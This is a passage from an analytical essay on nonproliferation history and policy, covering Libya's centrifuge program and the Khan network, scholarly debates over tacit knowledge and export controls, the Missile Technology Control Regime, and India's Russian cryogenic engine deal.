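When inspectors arrived in January 2004, they found the P-2 parts boxed and unopened. The unopened crates are weak evidence that Libya lacked the know-how to use what it bought, though writers on its program often interpret them that way. Even an excellent engineer could not have finished a P-2 without the missing rotating parts.

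Those parts are harder to make than most of the rest, and Khan's network seems to have struggled to get them made. The study that Dawn summarised found no workshop that had definitely agreed to produce them. The network may have planned for Libya's new workshop to make whatever the network could not buy. The Malaysian factory made 14 other kinds of part, and its representatives later said they had thought these were for the oil and gas industry. If that is true, a competent factory could make much of a centrifuge from drawings without knowing what it was for.

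Libya was short of uranium gas too. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate by 1981, but it never acquired a plant that could turn this into gas for centrifuges. It discussed buying 20 tonnes of gas from Khan's network and received about two, roughly enough for a small pilot centrifuge plant.

Libya's trouble with an earlier purchase is better evidence of missing know-how. In 1986 it received a uranium conversion plant in modules from Japan, without instructions for assembling or operating it. The Libyans did not assemble most of it until 1998, and they first tested it, without uranium, in early 2002. The plant wasn't designed to make uranium gas, and the supplier did not deliver the equipment the Libyans had ordered for that.

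The P-1s are the fairest test, because Libya had complete machines and could try to run them. Libya took three years to test one successfully and failed to finish a cascade of nine. Practice in assembly would surely have helped, and so would a better-organised country. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a program in which scientists often did not come to work and the government could not easily replace them. Telephones and photocopiers failed, and sand clogged the research reactor's pipes. Staff left some equipment in its packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would damage it, and when other equipment broke, nobody could repair it.

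Braut-Hegghammer blames Muammar Gaddafi's style of rule. He had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s to protect his own power, which left nobody able to plan a complicated project or check whether it was working. According to VCDNP, a Vienna research centre where she presented her book, she also argues that Gaddafi never made nuclear weapons his top priority. Libya received documents on designing and making a bomb in late 2001 or early 2002, but told IAEA inspectors that it had not checked whether they were credible. The IAEA found this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but its later investigation found no sign of work on a weapon.

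Libya spent at least $100 million on the network and kept trying for years, so weak demand alone doesn't explain its failed P-1 cascades. Its problems seem to have come mostly from a shortage of skilled people and working institutions, although the missing rotating parts would have stopped the larger P-2 plant however capable its engineers were. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." He had a reason to play down the value of what he had sold, but the inspectors' findings support him on Libya.

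### Montgomery's argument about tacit knowledge

*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery 2005) argued that a lack of tacit knowledge had limited Iran, Libya and North Korea, and that their extensive purchases had not significantly sped up their programs. This challenged a common view in Washington at the time, that only aggressive export controls or regime change could stop determined governments supplied by scattered networks.

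Montgomery also used tacit knowledge to explain the shape of the network. In passages quoted by Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, he described a wheel with Pakistan as the hub and its customers as the spokes, and said it developed partly because tacit knowledge is hard to pass on. His reasoning seems to be that a country that hasn't mastered centrifuges can't teach others to use them, so every customer has to go back to Pakistan. If so, other governments can do the most good by putting pressure on Pakistan. He recommended a mixture of benefits, credible threats and clear limits.

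Libya fits this argument well, with one possible partial exception to the hub-and-spoke pattern. Some American officials suspected that Libya's uranium gas came from North Korea. If so, it would still have reached Libya through Khan's network, and the IAEA could not confirm where the gas was made.

Iran and North Korea are harder for Montgomery to explain. Five years after his article, North Korea appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges running, and Iran later built a large enrichment program. He can reasonably reply that he called them slow and did not say they would fail. Iran needed about two decades to test a centrifuge based on a new design. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make it happen sooner. On this evidence, missing tacit knowledge delayed the buyers of centrifuges but did not permanently limit what they could achieve.

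The claim about hubs has held up less well. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and spent the following years under house arrest, so the hub had closed by the time Montgomery's article appeared. Iran and North Korea made most of their visible progress after it closed. RUSI notes that both relied heavily on their own illicit purchases, much as Pakistan had in the 1970s. Either they had already learned enough from Khan, or they could learn the rest by working on the machines themselves. Closing a hub may therefore do more to keep out new customers than to hold back existing ones.

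Tacit knowledge also can't explain why the customers had such different results. None had run centrifuge plants before, and as far as we know none received thorough practical training from Khan. They differed much more in their domestic capabilities. The governments of Iran and North Korea could keep engineers working on a problem for years, and Libya's could not. In 2016 Braut-Hegghammer cited Iran as an example of a strong state that was much more likely to succeed. Absorptive capacity therefore seems to explain the customers' different results better than the know-how in Khan's package does, although it partly measures how quickly a country can produce its own tacit knowledge.

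In his newer essay, Montgomery goes further and argues that the network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall. Khan's customers inherited a poor design, and because they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. Knowledge of the machines also helped the United States and others sabotage Iran's program, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. His argument is plausible for Libya, where the purchases led to the program's exposure. It is less convincing for North Korea, which used the better of Khan's designs to enlarge its stockpile.

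How much Khan helped Iran depends on what it would have done without him. If Kemp is right that nearly any state can develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help, Iran may have lost time by starting with the P-1. But its engineers presumably learned something from handling real machines.

### The Tinner case and the surviving designs

The agencies that tracked centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to an Italian port had much more difficulty tracking know-how. In *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, Albright (2023) uses Swiss court records to examine the Tinners, a Swiss family that gave Libya's program extensive technical data and training. The family had received much technical help from Khan's network. Albright says the family's help was critical to the Libyan program and "all but invisible to authorities" for many years, until Libya gave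 the program up. Swiss federal prosecutors later won their case against three family members.

Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear activities, governments report certain exports of nuclear equipment. Albright argues that the protocol's lists put too little emphasis on technical data, assistance and training, which a country needs to develop its own production. He wants international inspectors to pay more attention to them.

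Know-how is also harder to take back than machines, as the Bucy task force had warned. Libya handed the inspectors two compact discs along with its paper drawings. One held a full set of P-1 drawings with manuals for assembly and testing, and the other held similar information on the P-2. The United States could ship the centrifuges out of Libya and seal them, but nobody could be certain that the discs were the only copies. Libya said it had never received weapon designs in electronic form, which the IAEA remarked was practically impossible to prove or disprove.

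The IAEA had more reason to worry by 2008, when it reported that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. This included information on nuclear weapon design. Some members of the network had documents on making weapon parts that were more up to date than a related document found in Iran. The IAEA did not name these members or say how many copies existed.

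In 2003 Libya had the full drawings and manuals for two centrifuges and still could not build a working cascade, which suggests that such files are less dangerous than they sound. But they could be much more useful to a country with better engineers, and unlike the second-hand P-1s, they do not wear out.

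## Could countries have built centrifuges without outside help?

Denying a rival hardware or know-how won't stop it if its own engineers can design the machine and build it from ordinary parts. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former science adviser to the State Department, argues that the basic gas centrifuge became such a machine decades ago. His *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and draws on formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

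### A machine the Manhattan Project could have built

Centrifuges could probably have enriched uranium during the Second World War. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises Kemp's research on why they didn't. American planners at first preferred centrifuges to gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and in 1941 they gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money. But they left all the work to one laboratory, run by Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. Beams could not make his machines reliable enough, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944.

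Austrian and German scientists whom the Soviet army had captured solved the problem. They started from an unsuccessful American design and had a good centrifuge by 1953. Their main improvements were fairly simple:

- The rotor spun on the tip of a needle, with almost no friction.
- Loose bearings and weak damping let the rotor find its own balance.
- Electromagnetic fields drove the rotor, as in an electric motor.

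Kemp found that engineers had invented most of these solutions around 1900, so American workshops could have made a working centrifuge during the war, but Beams lacked the right design. The captives had longer to work on the problem, and with more time Beams might have found the design himself.

The design then spread through people and documents. After the captives went home in 1956, West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch engineers learned the basic ideas from one during a long conversation at a conference. The United States paid another, Gernot Zippe, to reproduce the Soviet machine in Virginia, and released his reports between 1958 and 1960. According to a February 1960 memorandum in the Wilson Center's digital archive, centrifuges could let as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries produce uranium for bombs. The United States persuaded research programs across the West to keep their new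 work secret, but Zippe's reports were already in circulation.

### Fourteen countries

In a chapter of Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Of these, 17 began with small, simple machines, and 14 developed these machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons.

A group of 10 to 20 engineers typically needed one to two years to build a prototype. The programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British programs of 1960 each took about 15 months, with no more than 15 technical staff and the kind of metalworking tools a college workshop might have. Australia's program was the slowest, at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six.

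Making centrifuges in quantity takes more labour but less skill. A country needs about 5,000 of the simple machines to produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze the uranium. An assembly line making 20 a day would produce that many in a year, and Kemp thinks 15 to 30 workers could run it. Britain hired milkmen to make parts for its first pilot plant. In 1959 a German firm offered an early version for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 dollars. At that price, 5,000 would cost roughly $9 million.

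A complete centrifuge plant would cost more, perhaps $20 million, and would fit in a high-school cafeteria, according to Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). By contrast, the wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

Export control lists cover few of the parts needed to build a centrifuge. They include tubes already shaped into rotors, but most countries could buy unshaped material and form the tubes themselves. They also include electronic drives designed for high-speed centrifuges, but British engineers ran their first machines with hi-fi amplifiers. Kemp concludes that supply controls can no longer stop a country from building basic centrifuges.

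However, "without foreign assistance" here means only that a country had no foreign supplier of machines. Almost all the programs that began after Zippe's reports came out used the design in them as a starting point, and some also had a foreign teacher. Kemp's examples of independent development include the American program, which Zippe himself worked on, and the British one, although the United States deliberately passed the technology to Britain in 1960. The speed of these programs is good evidence that denying hardware achieves little once the design of a simple machine is public. It doesn't show that they would have been as fast without the design, and Beams's failure suggests they might not have been.

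Generalizing from fourteen countries to "nearly any" country is also uncertain. Kemp believes that the early programs in China, Pakistan, India, Iran, South Africa and Brazil had either succeeded already or would almost certainly have done so if left alone. For those that then accepted foreign help, this is a judgement about what would have happened without it. A country that tried to build centrifuges, failed and kept quiet about it would not be in his sample, which may make success look more common than it was.

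### What controls can still do

Kemp does not want to abolish controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, and can add to the difficulties of governments that already struggle to run a research program, such as those of Libya and Iraq. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, similarly describes controls as a temporary hurdle. They cause delay and extra cost because a country without suppliers has to develop the machine and fix its faults by itself.

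Controls may even make some programs harder to find. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of such plants only some 34 years later, after the Soviet collapse. In 1964, American analysts were confident that China had no centrifuges, but Chinese engineers were already working on a second generation. Countries that bought from known smugglers ran a greater risk of discovery, although Libya escaped notice for about 16 years. Kemp therefore worries that closing the black market will encourage future programs to rely on their own engineers and stay hidden. Governments can block the sale of ordinary items to a weapons program only if they know it exists.

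Other technology may have made centrifuge plants harder to hide since then. Kemp wrote that these plants lack the visible and thermal signs that satellites can use to find reactors. Montgomery, in his 2025 essay on emerging technologies, replies that a building full of centrifuges gives off heat, and that this heat probably led to the discovery of North Korea's secret plant at Kangson.

### Capable countries that stopped

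Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not build a bomb. Kemp accepts that most countries with the capability have stopped short of building one, and told MIT News that they seem satisfied with having the option. Montgomery similarly thinks that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored nuclear weapons but went no further because they lacked motivation.

This restraint supports Kemp's view that governments should focus more on why countries want nuclear weapons. But it limits what we can learn about weapons programs from his fourteen cases, because most of those countries did not have to build a large plant in secret, cut off from trade, for a ruler who demanded quick results.

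### Hymans on political interference

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones, though they should have taken less time if the weapons had become easier to build. His *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) counts 17 countries that decided to pursue a bomb, leaving out those that only explored the idea.

| | Projects begun before 1970 | Projects begun from 1970 |
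|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 7 | 10 |
| **Succeeded** | 7 | 3 |
| **Failed** | 0 | 6 |
| **Undecided** | 0 | 1 (Iran) |
| **Average time to success** | About 7 years | About 17 years |

Hymans attributes the decline mainly to management. Scientists and engineers do careful work when leaders respect their professional judgement, and strong state institutions help protect that judgement from political meddling. Many of the later projects began in countries where the ruler could overrule or frighten anyone. In those countries, more money and attention from the top may do harm because they come with orders.

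Iraq is his clearest example. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Iraqi program was slowly making progress in the 1980s until Saddam Hussein's cousin Hussein Kamel took it over in 1987. Kamel abruptly switched the program from electromagnetic enrichment to centrifuges. He set the scientists unrealistic deadlines and bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the program to foreign scrutiny. The switch wasted experience that Iraqi engineers had gained, which imported parts could not replace.

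Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp says running a research program is still hard, but he expects this to stop only a few future governments. Hymans thinks weak institutions are common among the governments most likely to want a bomb. Kemp also measures the time to a working centrifuge, whereas Hymans measures the time to a nuclear weapon, which requires much more.

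The figures do not prove that interference caused the decline. The 17-year average comes from three countries, South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29). Some projects ended for reasons that had little to do with management. Hymans counts South Korea's as a failure, but Kemp cites it as a success for diplomatic pressure. The break in 1970 also coincides with the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Supplier states tightened their controls soon afterwards. Hymans considers the treaty and several other explanations, but finds them insufficient.

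His reviewers disagreed about this. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) reports that the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other explanations, while Gaurav Kampani doubted that meddling leaders caused the failures. Hymans warns that all lists of past weapons projects are unreliable. He says other lists show the same trend, so the decline is probably real, but its cause is less certain.

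### Why did weapons programs buy abroad?

Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all started centrifuge work before they received outside help, according to Kemp. It is odd that these governments turned to foreigners if the machines were easy to make. They may have been right to doubt their own engineers, and they may also have been impatient. Montgomery suggests both motives.

Kemp thinks outside help often did little good, as with most of Khan's customers. His exceptions are Iraq and South Africa, where experienced German engineers gave sound advice early enough to bring forward a useful centrifuge program. He considers hands-on guidance and well-annotated designs especially dangerous. His concern about hands-on guidance agrees with the Bucy task force's emphasis on active teaching. The two exceptions show that know-how can save time even when a country could eventually manage alone.

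German engineers could help Iraq build a better centrifuge even while Kamel's bad management was damaging the wider program. We can't tell which effect would have been larger, because the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Individual programs may be unusual, so political scientists have also compared countries that received nuclear help with countries that did not. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) studies sensitive assistance, such as help with weapon designs, uranium enrichment or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Montgomery cites Kroenig's count of at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002. Kroenig found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and reasoned that they could skip stages of design and learn from more experienced scientists.

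Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) looks at civilian cooperation, such as supplying research reactors and training people to run them. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from the second half of the twentieth century and found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start weapons programs and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced military threats.

A later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, is more reassuring. It counts both pursuing and acquiring weapons as proliferation. It doesn't directly contradict Fuhrmann, because a country can sign many cooperation agreements without having a nuclear power program.

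Montgomery argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that assistance can slow a badly managed program. The governments that seek help are often the least able to use it, particularly where rulers govern through personal followers. A foreign design may require precision workshops or easy access to aluminium that the recipient lacks. The recipient may also keep buying parts instead of learning to make them.

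These results are compatible, because Kroenig's main result concerns whether a country acquires a bomb, while Montgomery's concerns how well it uses help along the way. Foreign help could lead more governments to start a program and enable some to finish, but put others on a slower path.

### Selection bias

All these comparisons are subject to selection bias. Suppliers choose whom to help and buyers choose whether to ask, so countries that receive help may already differ from those that don't.

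Comparing the success rates of countries that did and didn't receive foreign help can mislead, because industrial strength may affect both who gets help and who succeeds. Suppose ten countries want a bomb and foreign help makes no difference. Four of the five with strong industries succeed, as does one of the five with weak industries. If suppliers help only the strong countries, 80 per cent of recipients succeed, against 20 per cent of the rest, and help appears to work very well. If only the weak countries ask for help, the figures reverse and help appears to do harm.

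Some suppliers probably prefer allies whose scientists are already competent, which would make the effect Kroenig found look too large. Some governments probably look abroad because their own programs are failing, which would make help look useless or harmful and exaggerate the effect Montgomery found. Researchers can compare countries with similar incomes and industries, but they can't easily measure a ruler's determination or a supplier's private opinion of the recipient's engineers.

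Having only ten successes on Hymans's list makes this worse, because changing one or two entries can matter. He removed Argentina from his initial list because his own research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He also dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he regarded its 2006 test as a failure.

### Separating the machines from the instructions

The statistical studies provide little evidence on whether hardware or know-how matters more, because their measures mostly combine the two. Sensitive assistance can be an enrichment plant or a weapon design. A civilian agreement may provide a reactor and its fuel, or mainly courses for engineers. If recipients do better, the cause could be the machines, the training or both.

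Researchers could classify each transfer by what the recipient got, but with about fourteen sensitive transfers, each group would contain only a few, and many transfers would belong in more than one. Histories of individual programs are less systematic but more useful for this question, because they show what a program already had when a design or an adviser arrived.

Montgomery's 2025 essay follows this approach by separating gaining access to a technology from putting it into production, fitting it into an existing program and surviving other countries' attempts to stop it.

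He applies this to 3D printing, which could make some centrifuge parts from digital files. The files are easy to copy, but printing good parts takes skill and suitable machines, and governments already control some of the metal powders. An unusual order for these powders could also reveal a secret program, as orders for aluminium tubes have done. These obstacles matter most for advanced centrifuges, since Kemp's simple machines don't need a 3D printer or unusual materials.

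## What did missile technology controls delay?

The governments that founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) thought missiles were the most destabilising way to deliver nuclear weapons, and wanted to make them harder for other countries to get. In most disputes over missile exports, hardware and know-how are hard to separate. India's order for a rocket engine is an exception, because Russia delivered finished engines but withheld the technology for making them.

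### How the MTCR works

Five Western governments began formal talks on missile exports in 1983, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. Canada and Japan joined them later, and the seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime on 16 April 1987. They set the threshold at missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) explains that the founders expected a first nuclear warhead to weigh at least 500 kilograms and a strategic strike to need a range of at least 300 kilometres.

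In 1992 the members extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Because these weapons can be lighter, many more missiles and drones can carry them, and officials now have to rely more on judging what a buyer intends.

The MTCR divides its control list into two categories:

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete systems** | Rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Other rockets and drones with a range of 300 km |
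| **Other items** | Major subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets; their factories; related software and technology | Less sensitive parts, materials and technology, many with civilian uses |
| **Usual decision** | Refuse, except on rare occasions; never export the factories | Decide case by case; usually refuse if the item seems meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction |

Technical data for a large missile are in Category I along with the missile itself, so the same presumption of refusal applies to engine drawings as to the engine. Members may occasionally sell a large missile to an ally, but they may never export production facilities for Category I items, which is the only absolute ban. The Bucy task force had similarly put turnkey factories at the top of its ranking.

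The regime has no inspectors and no penalties. Members agree to consult each other before selling an item that another member has refused to sell. Since 2003 they have also had to control unlisted items that a buyer may want for delivering weapons of mass destruction. US law goes further by requiring sanctions against anyone who exports controlled items to certain countries. The Arms Control Association says these sanctions typically last two years.

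### Membership and recent rule changes

The regime still has 35 members, according to the MTCR's *Our Mission*. The newest, India, joined in 2016. China applied in 2004, but the members rejected it because they worried that Chinese companies were still supplying missile programs in countries such as North Korea.

The MTCR makes all decisions by consensus, and both Russia and Ukraine are members. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the war between them continued to affect the work of the export control regimes in 2025, although the regimes still made small updates to their control lists. Brazil has chaired the MTCR since November 2023, although a chair normally serves for about a year.

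The main changes of 2025 and early 2026 were to American policy and did not alter the MTCR's own guidelines. In January 2025 President Biden issued a memorandum that made it easier to export Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to certain partners but kept the ban on exporting production facilities. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) presents the easier exports as a way to strengthen allied defences and the American defence industry.

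In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made a smaller change, which lets companies export some civil drones below the Category I threshold to close partners without an individual licence (*Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, 2026).

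American critics disagree about whether this loosening is wise. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform, arguing that selling American missiles and drones to selected countries improves security. Van Diepen, a former State Department official who worked on nonproliferation, objects in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that other suppliers will claim the same freedom to help their own friends. He expects this particularly with exports that suppliers describe as space technology.

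### India's contract with Glavkosmos

India's dispute with the United States was about a space rocket. ISRO, the Indian space agency, wanted a cryogenic engine for the upper stage of its GSLV, a rocket for launching communications satellites. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives a lot of thrust for the weight of fuel, but it is hard to build. ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* notes that hydrogen liquefies at −253°C and oxygen at −183°C, and the pumps must turn at around 40,000 revolutions per minute.

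In 1991 ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space industry. According to FlightGlobal, the original deal was for two engines and a transfer of the technology. The contract was worth about $350 million, more than India's space budget for 1995–96.

Rocket engines are in Category I even if the rocket will only launch satellites. In May 1992 the US government said that all the MTCR's members had found the contract inconsistent with the guidelines, according to a statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists. That month it imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. Neither India nor Russia, which had inherited the contract, belonged to the MTCR at the time.

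Russia gave way in July 1993. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Clinton administration had threatened more sanctions but also held out the prospect of "billions" in contracts, including launches of American commercial satellites on Russian rockets. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, announced that Russia would supply ready-made engines but no further technology or production facilities. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) recounts that he later told a parliamentary hearing American goodwill was worth about $600 million to Russia. He also said cancelling the contract would remove a possible competitor in the satellite-launching business.

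| | 1991 contract | Renegotiated contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Engines for flight** | 2 | 7 |
| **Mock-ups for ground tests** | None reported | 2 |
| **Technology and production equipment** | Included | Withheld |

Some reports give other numbers for the new contract, but most are easy to reconcile. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* quotes an Indian minister who told parliament that Russia would sell four engines at first and possibly three more later. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* gives a maximum of nine, which would fit seven flight engines and two mock-ups. A representative of the Russian supplier later told Frontline, an Indian magazine, that the supplier had delivered four complete stages and would deliver three more.

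### What India had already received

By July 1993 Glavkosmos had been working on the contract for about two years. A spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that it had already transferred about 80 per cent of the technology and that the Indians were "ready to produce." An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest. Both had reasons to exaggerate, since Glavkosmos wanted to show that cancelling was pointless and the US government wanted its agreement to look worthwhile.

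Some know-how may also have reached India after the announcement. Glavkosmos said it would keep fulfilling the contract until the Russian government ordered it to stop. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) cites an ISRO annual report that dates the formal suspension to October. Indian space scientists claimed that Russian experts had given Indian colleagues drawings of the engine despite American objections.

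India therefore had finished engines and probably a good deal of codified knowledge, but not the production equipment or the rest of the promised technology. Its case is a good test of what a buyer can do with a product and some of its documents, but a poorer test of denying know-how alone, because Russia also withheld production hardware.

### Twenty years to an Indian engine

ISRO had some experience of its own with cryogenic engines. In the 1980s it tested a small one, with one tonne of thrust, for up to 600 seconds, according to Frontline's *The cryogenic quest*. In April 1994 it started a project to build a full-sized engine and stage closely modelled on the Russian design.

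ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, told The Hindu in July 1993 that a GSLV with an Indian engine would be ready to fly in about four years. The GSLV first flew in 2001, with a Russian engine. ISRO did not try an Indian engine in flight until April 2010. The engine failed to ignite, and the failure destroyed a communications satellite.

SpaceNews reports that a second attempt, in August 2013, was called off two hours before lift-off because of a fuel leak in a different stage. The Indian engine first worked in flight on 5 January 2014. The Indian government confirmed that date to parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014). That was the GSLV's eighth flight, and six of the first seven had used Russian stages.

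### How much of the delay came from the denial?

Rao's forecast implied an Indian engine by mid-1997, about sixteen and a half years before the first success. But he made the forecast as Russia was withdrawing the technology, so the gap mostly measures how badly ISRO underestimated the remaining work.

The GSLV's schedule gives a better upper limit on the delay. The rocket first flew in 2001, and an Indian engine could not have flown before then, so the denial delayed the engine's first successful flight by at most about thirteen years, unless the dispute also held up the rest of the rocket.

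The true delay is probably well below thirteen years. Even with the full transfer, ISRO would have needed time to learn how to make the engine. Soviet factories had struggled with a complete Japanese memory plant, although ISRO may have been better at absorbing technology. The single ignition failure in 2010 also accounts for almost four of the years, and a better-taught team could have had a similar failure.

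ISRO's earlier choices also contributed to the delay. Frontline argues that it would have had cryogenic technology much earlier if it had continued an earlier project to develop a semi-cryogenic engine, which burns liquid oxygen with a fuel that does not need extreme cold. Its leaders preferred the French Viking engine, for which about 35 ISRO engineers had done 100 person-years of work in France. Viking became the basis of another successful Indian rocket. This suggests ISRO could learn well from direct contact with foreign engineers, but Viking was a simpler engine because its propellants don't need refrigeration.

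The Russian engines may also have slowed the Indian project, because they let ISRO keep launching without an engine of its own. ISRO still cared about the GSLV, which took almost half of its 1995–96 budget, but having the Russian engines made it easier to wait for an Indian one.

But ISRO needed sixteen years to reach a first flight test, although it had engines to examine, a proven design to follow and, if Glavkosmos was right, most of the technology. This supports the American diplomat's view that the technology it lacked mattered. A delay of several years seems likely, but the evidence can't show how much of it came from missing instruction and how much from missing production equipment.

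### Did the denial slow India's missiles?

The US government justified the denial as a way to limit missile proliferation, but it seems to have done little to limit it. The Week points out that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. The Wire, an Indian news site, explains that a military missile has to be ready at very short notice, whereas fuelling a cryogenic engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days. Meanwhile, India deployed missiles with ranges of more than 1,000 kilometres and began testing others with much longer ranges.

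A better argument for applying the rule consistently is that an exception for India could have weakened the West's case against the space programs of Iran and North Korea. The MTCR says its guidelines are not meant to impede national space programs, but also that the technology in a space rocket is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile. Van Diepen says Western governments have relied on this similarity to oppose both countries' programs. Even so, the direct effect of the denial was to delay a satellite launcher.

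It didn't greatly reduce India's access to space either, since Russia had sold India enough engines for seven flights. The rocket had other problems. ISRO counted only three of the rocket's first seven flights as successes, according to *Indian Satellite Launch Marks Big Success for New Rocket Engine*, and The Space Review reports failures with both Russian and Indian engines.

The pressure on Russia may have mattered more for other countries than for India. Russia had been a major supplier outside the MTCR, but in 1995 it joined and formally committed to restraint. In exchange, the United States gave Russia access to the satellite market and a part in the American space station.

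### Condor II

Condor II was a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s to build a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Argentina led the development, and Egypt and Iraq supplied much of the money. The partners depended on West European companies for both hardware and know-how, so European governments could do a lot of damage to the project by restricting a fairly small number of firms.

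The Condor II missile project broke up within a few years of the MTCR's creation. Egypt withdrew around the end of the 1980s, and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, cancelled what was left in the early 1990s. The Arms Control Association lists Condor II among the programs that the MTCR has received credit for slowing or stopping.

The project lost its suppliers and the demand for its missile at the same time. Argentina was short of money after an economic crisis, and Menem wanted better relations with the United States. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and then faced an embargo and a war. Argentina might have continued more slowly with its own engineers if its government had still wanted the missile. Export controls made continuing more expensive and probably made it easier for Menem to give up the project.

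Condor II is weak evidence about whether denying know-how or denying hardware works better, because the companies withdrew their parts, production equipment and engineers' advice at roughly the same time, and the partners also ran out of money.

### North Korea's missiles

North Korea's program avoided most of these weaknesses. The country is generally thought to have obtained Soviet-designed short-range Scud missiles from Egypt by the early 1980s, several years before the MTCR was created. It then produced its own versions and sold some to Iran during the Iran–Iraq War. The Arms Control Association says that China, which has never joined the MTCR, also supplied North Korea with sensitive technology.

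The Scud was a good missile to copy because it used an old liquid-fuelled design, and North Korea had complete examples to take apart. Western intelligence agencies usually attribute the first North Korean versions to reverse engineering, but some missile specialists doubt that the country could have progressed so fast without Soviet or Russian help. If they are right, North Korea's success is weaker evidence of what a country can learn from hardware alone.

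North Korea also had less to lose than Argentina. Its government did not want to join the MTCR and had little trade with the West for sanctions to cut off. It was willing to keep spending on missiles through a severe economic crisis, and export sales helped pay for them.

North Korea then became a supplier itself. While Khan was selling centrifuges to North Korea, it was helping Pakistan build a missile. The Arms Control Association calls North Korea the "primary source" of ballistic missile proliferation. So one country that had mastered an old missile could supply several others without permission from any MTCR member. The MTCR could still make better materials and guidance equipment harder to buy, but it could no longer keep the basic missile from North Korea's customers.

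### Former Soviet engineers

Western governments worried in the 1990s that unemployed Soviet weapons specialists would take their skills abroad. In the best-known incident, in late 1992, Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Dozens of people were reportedly involved, many of them from the Makeyev design bureau, which had developed the Soviet navy's submarine missiles.

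The incident is good evidence that North Korea was recruiting experienced people, but it doesn't show how many others got through or what they worked on. A specialist can also advise a foreign program without moving there, by making short visits or sending drawings.

Russian help to India may have taken this less visible form. The scientists who claimed to have the engine drawings said they got them from Russian experts. According to the Wisconsin Project's list of press reports, Russia also helped India develop the Sagarika, a submarine-launched missile, from the mid-1990s. If those reports are accurate, some help continued around the time Russia joined the MTCR, although they don't show whether it came from individuals, companies or the government.

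Western governments and Russia responded partly by paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research at home, through a centre that opened in Moscow in 1994. The pay made foreign offers less attractive without requiring anyone to track each engineer. Its effect on emigration is hard to measure because nobody knows how many would otherwise have accepted a foreign job.

### Export controls, diplomatic pressure or falling demand?

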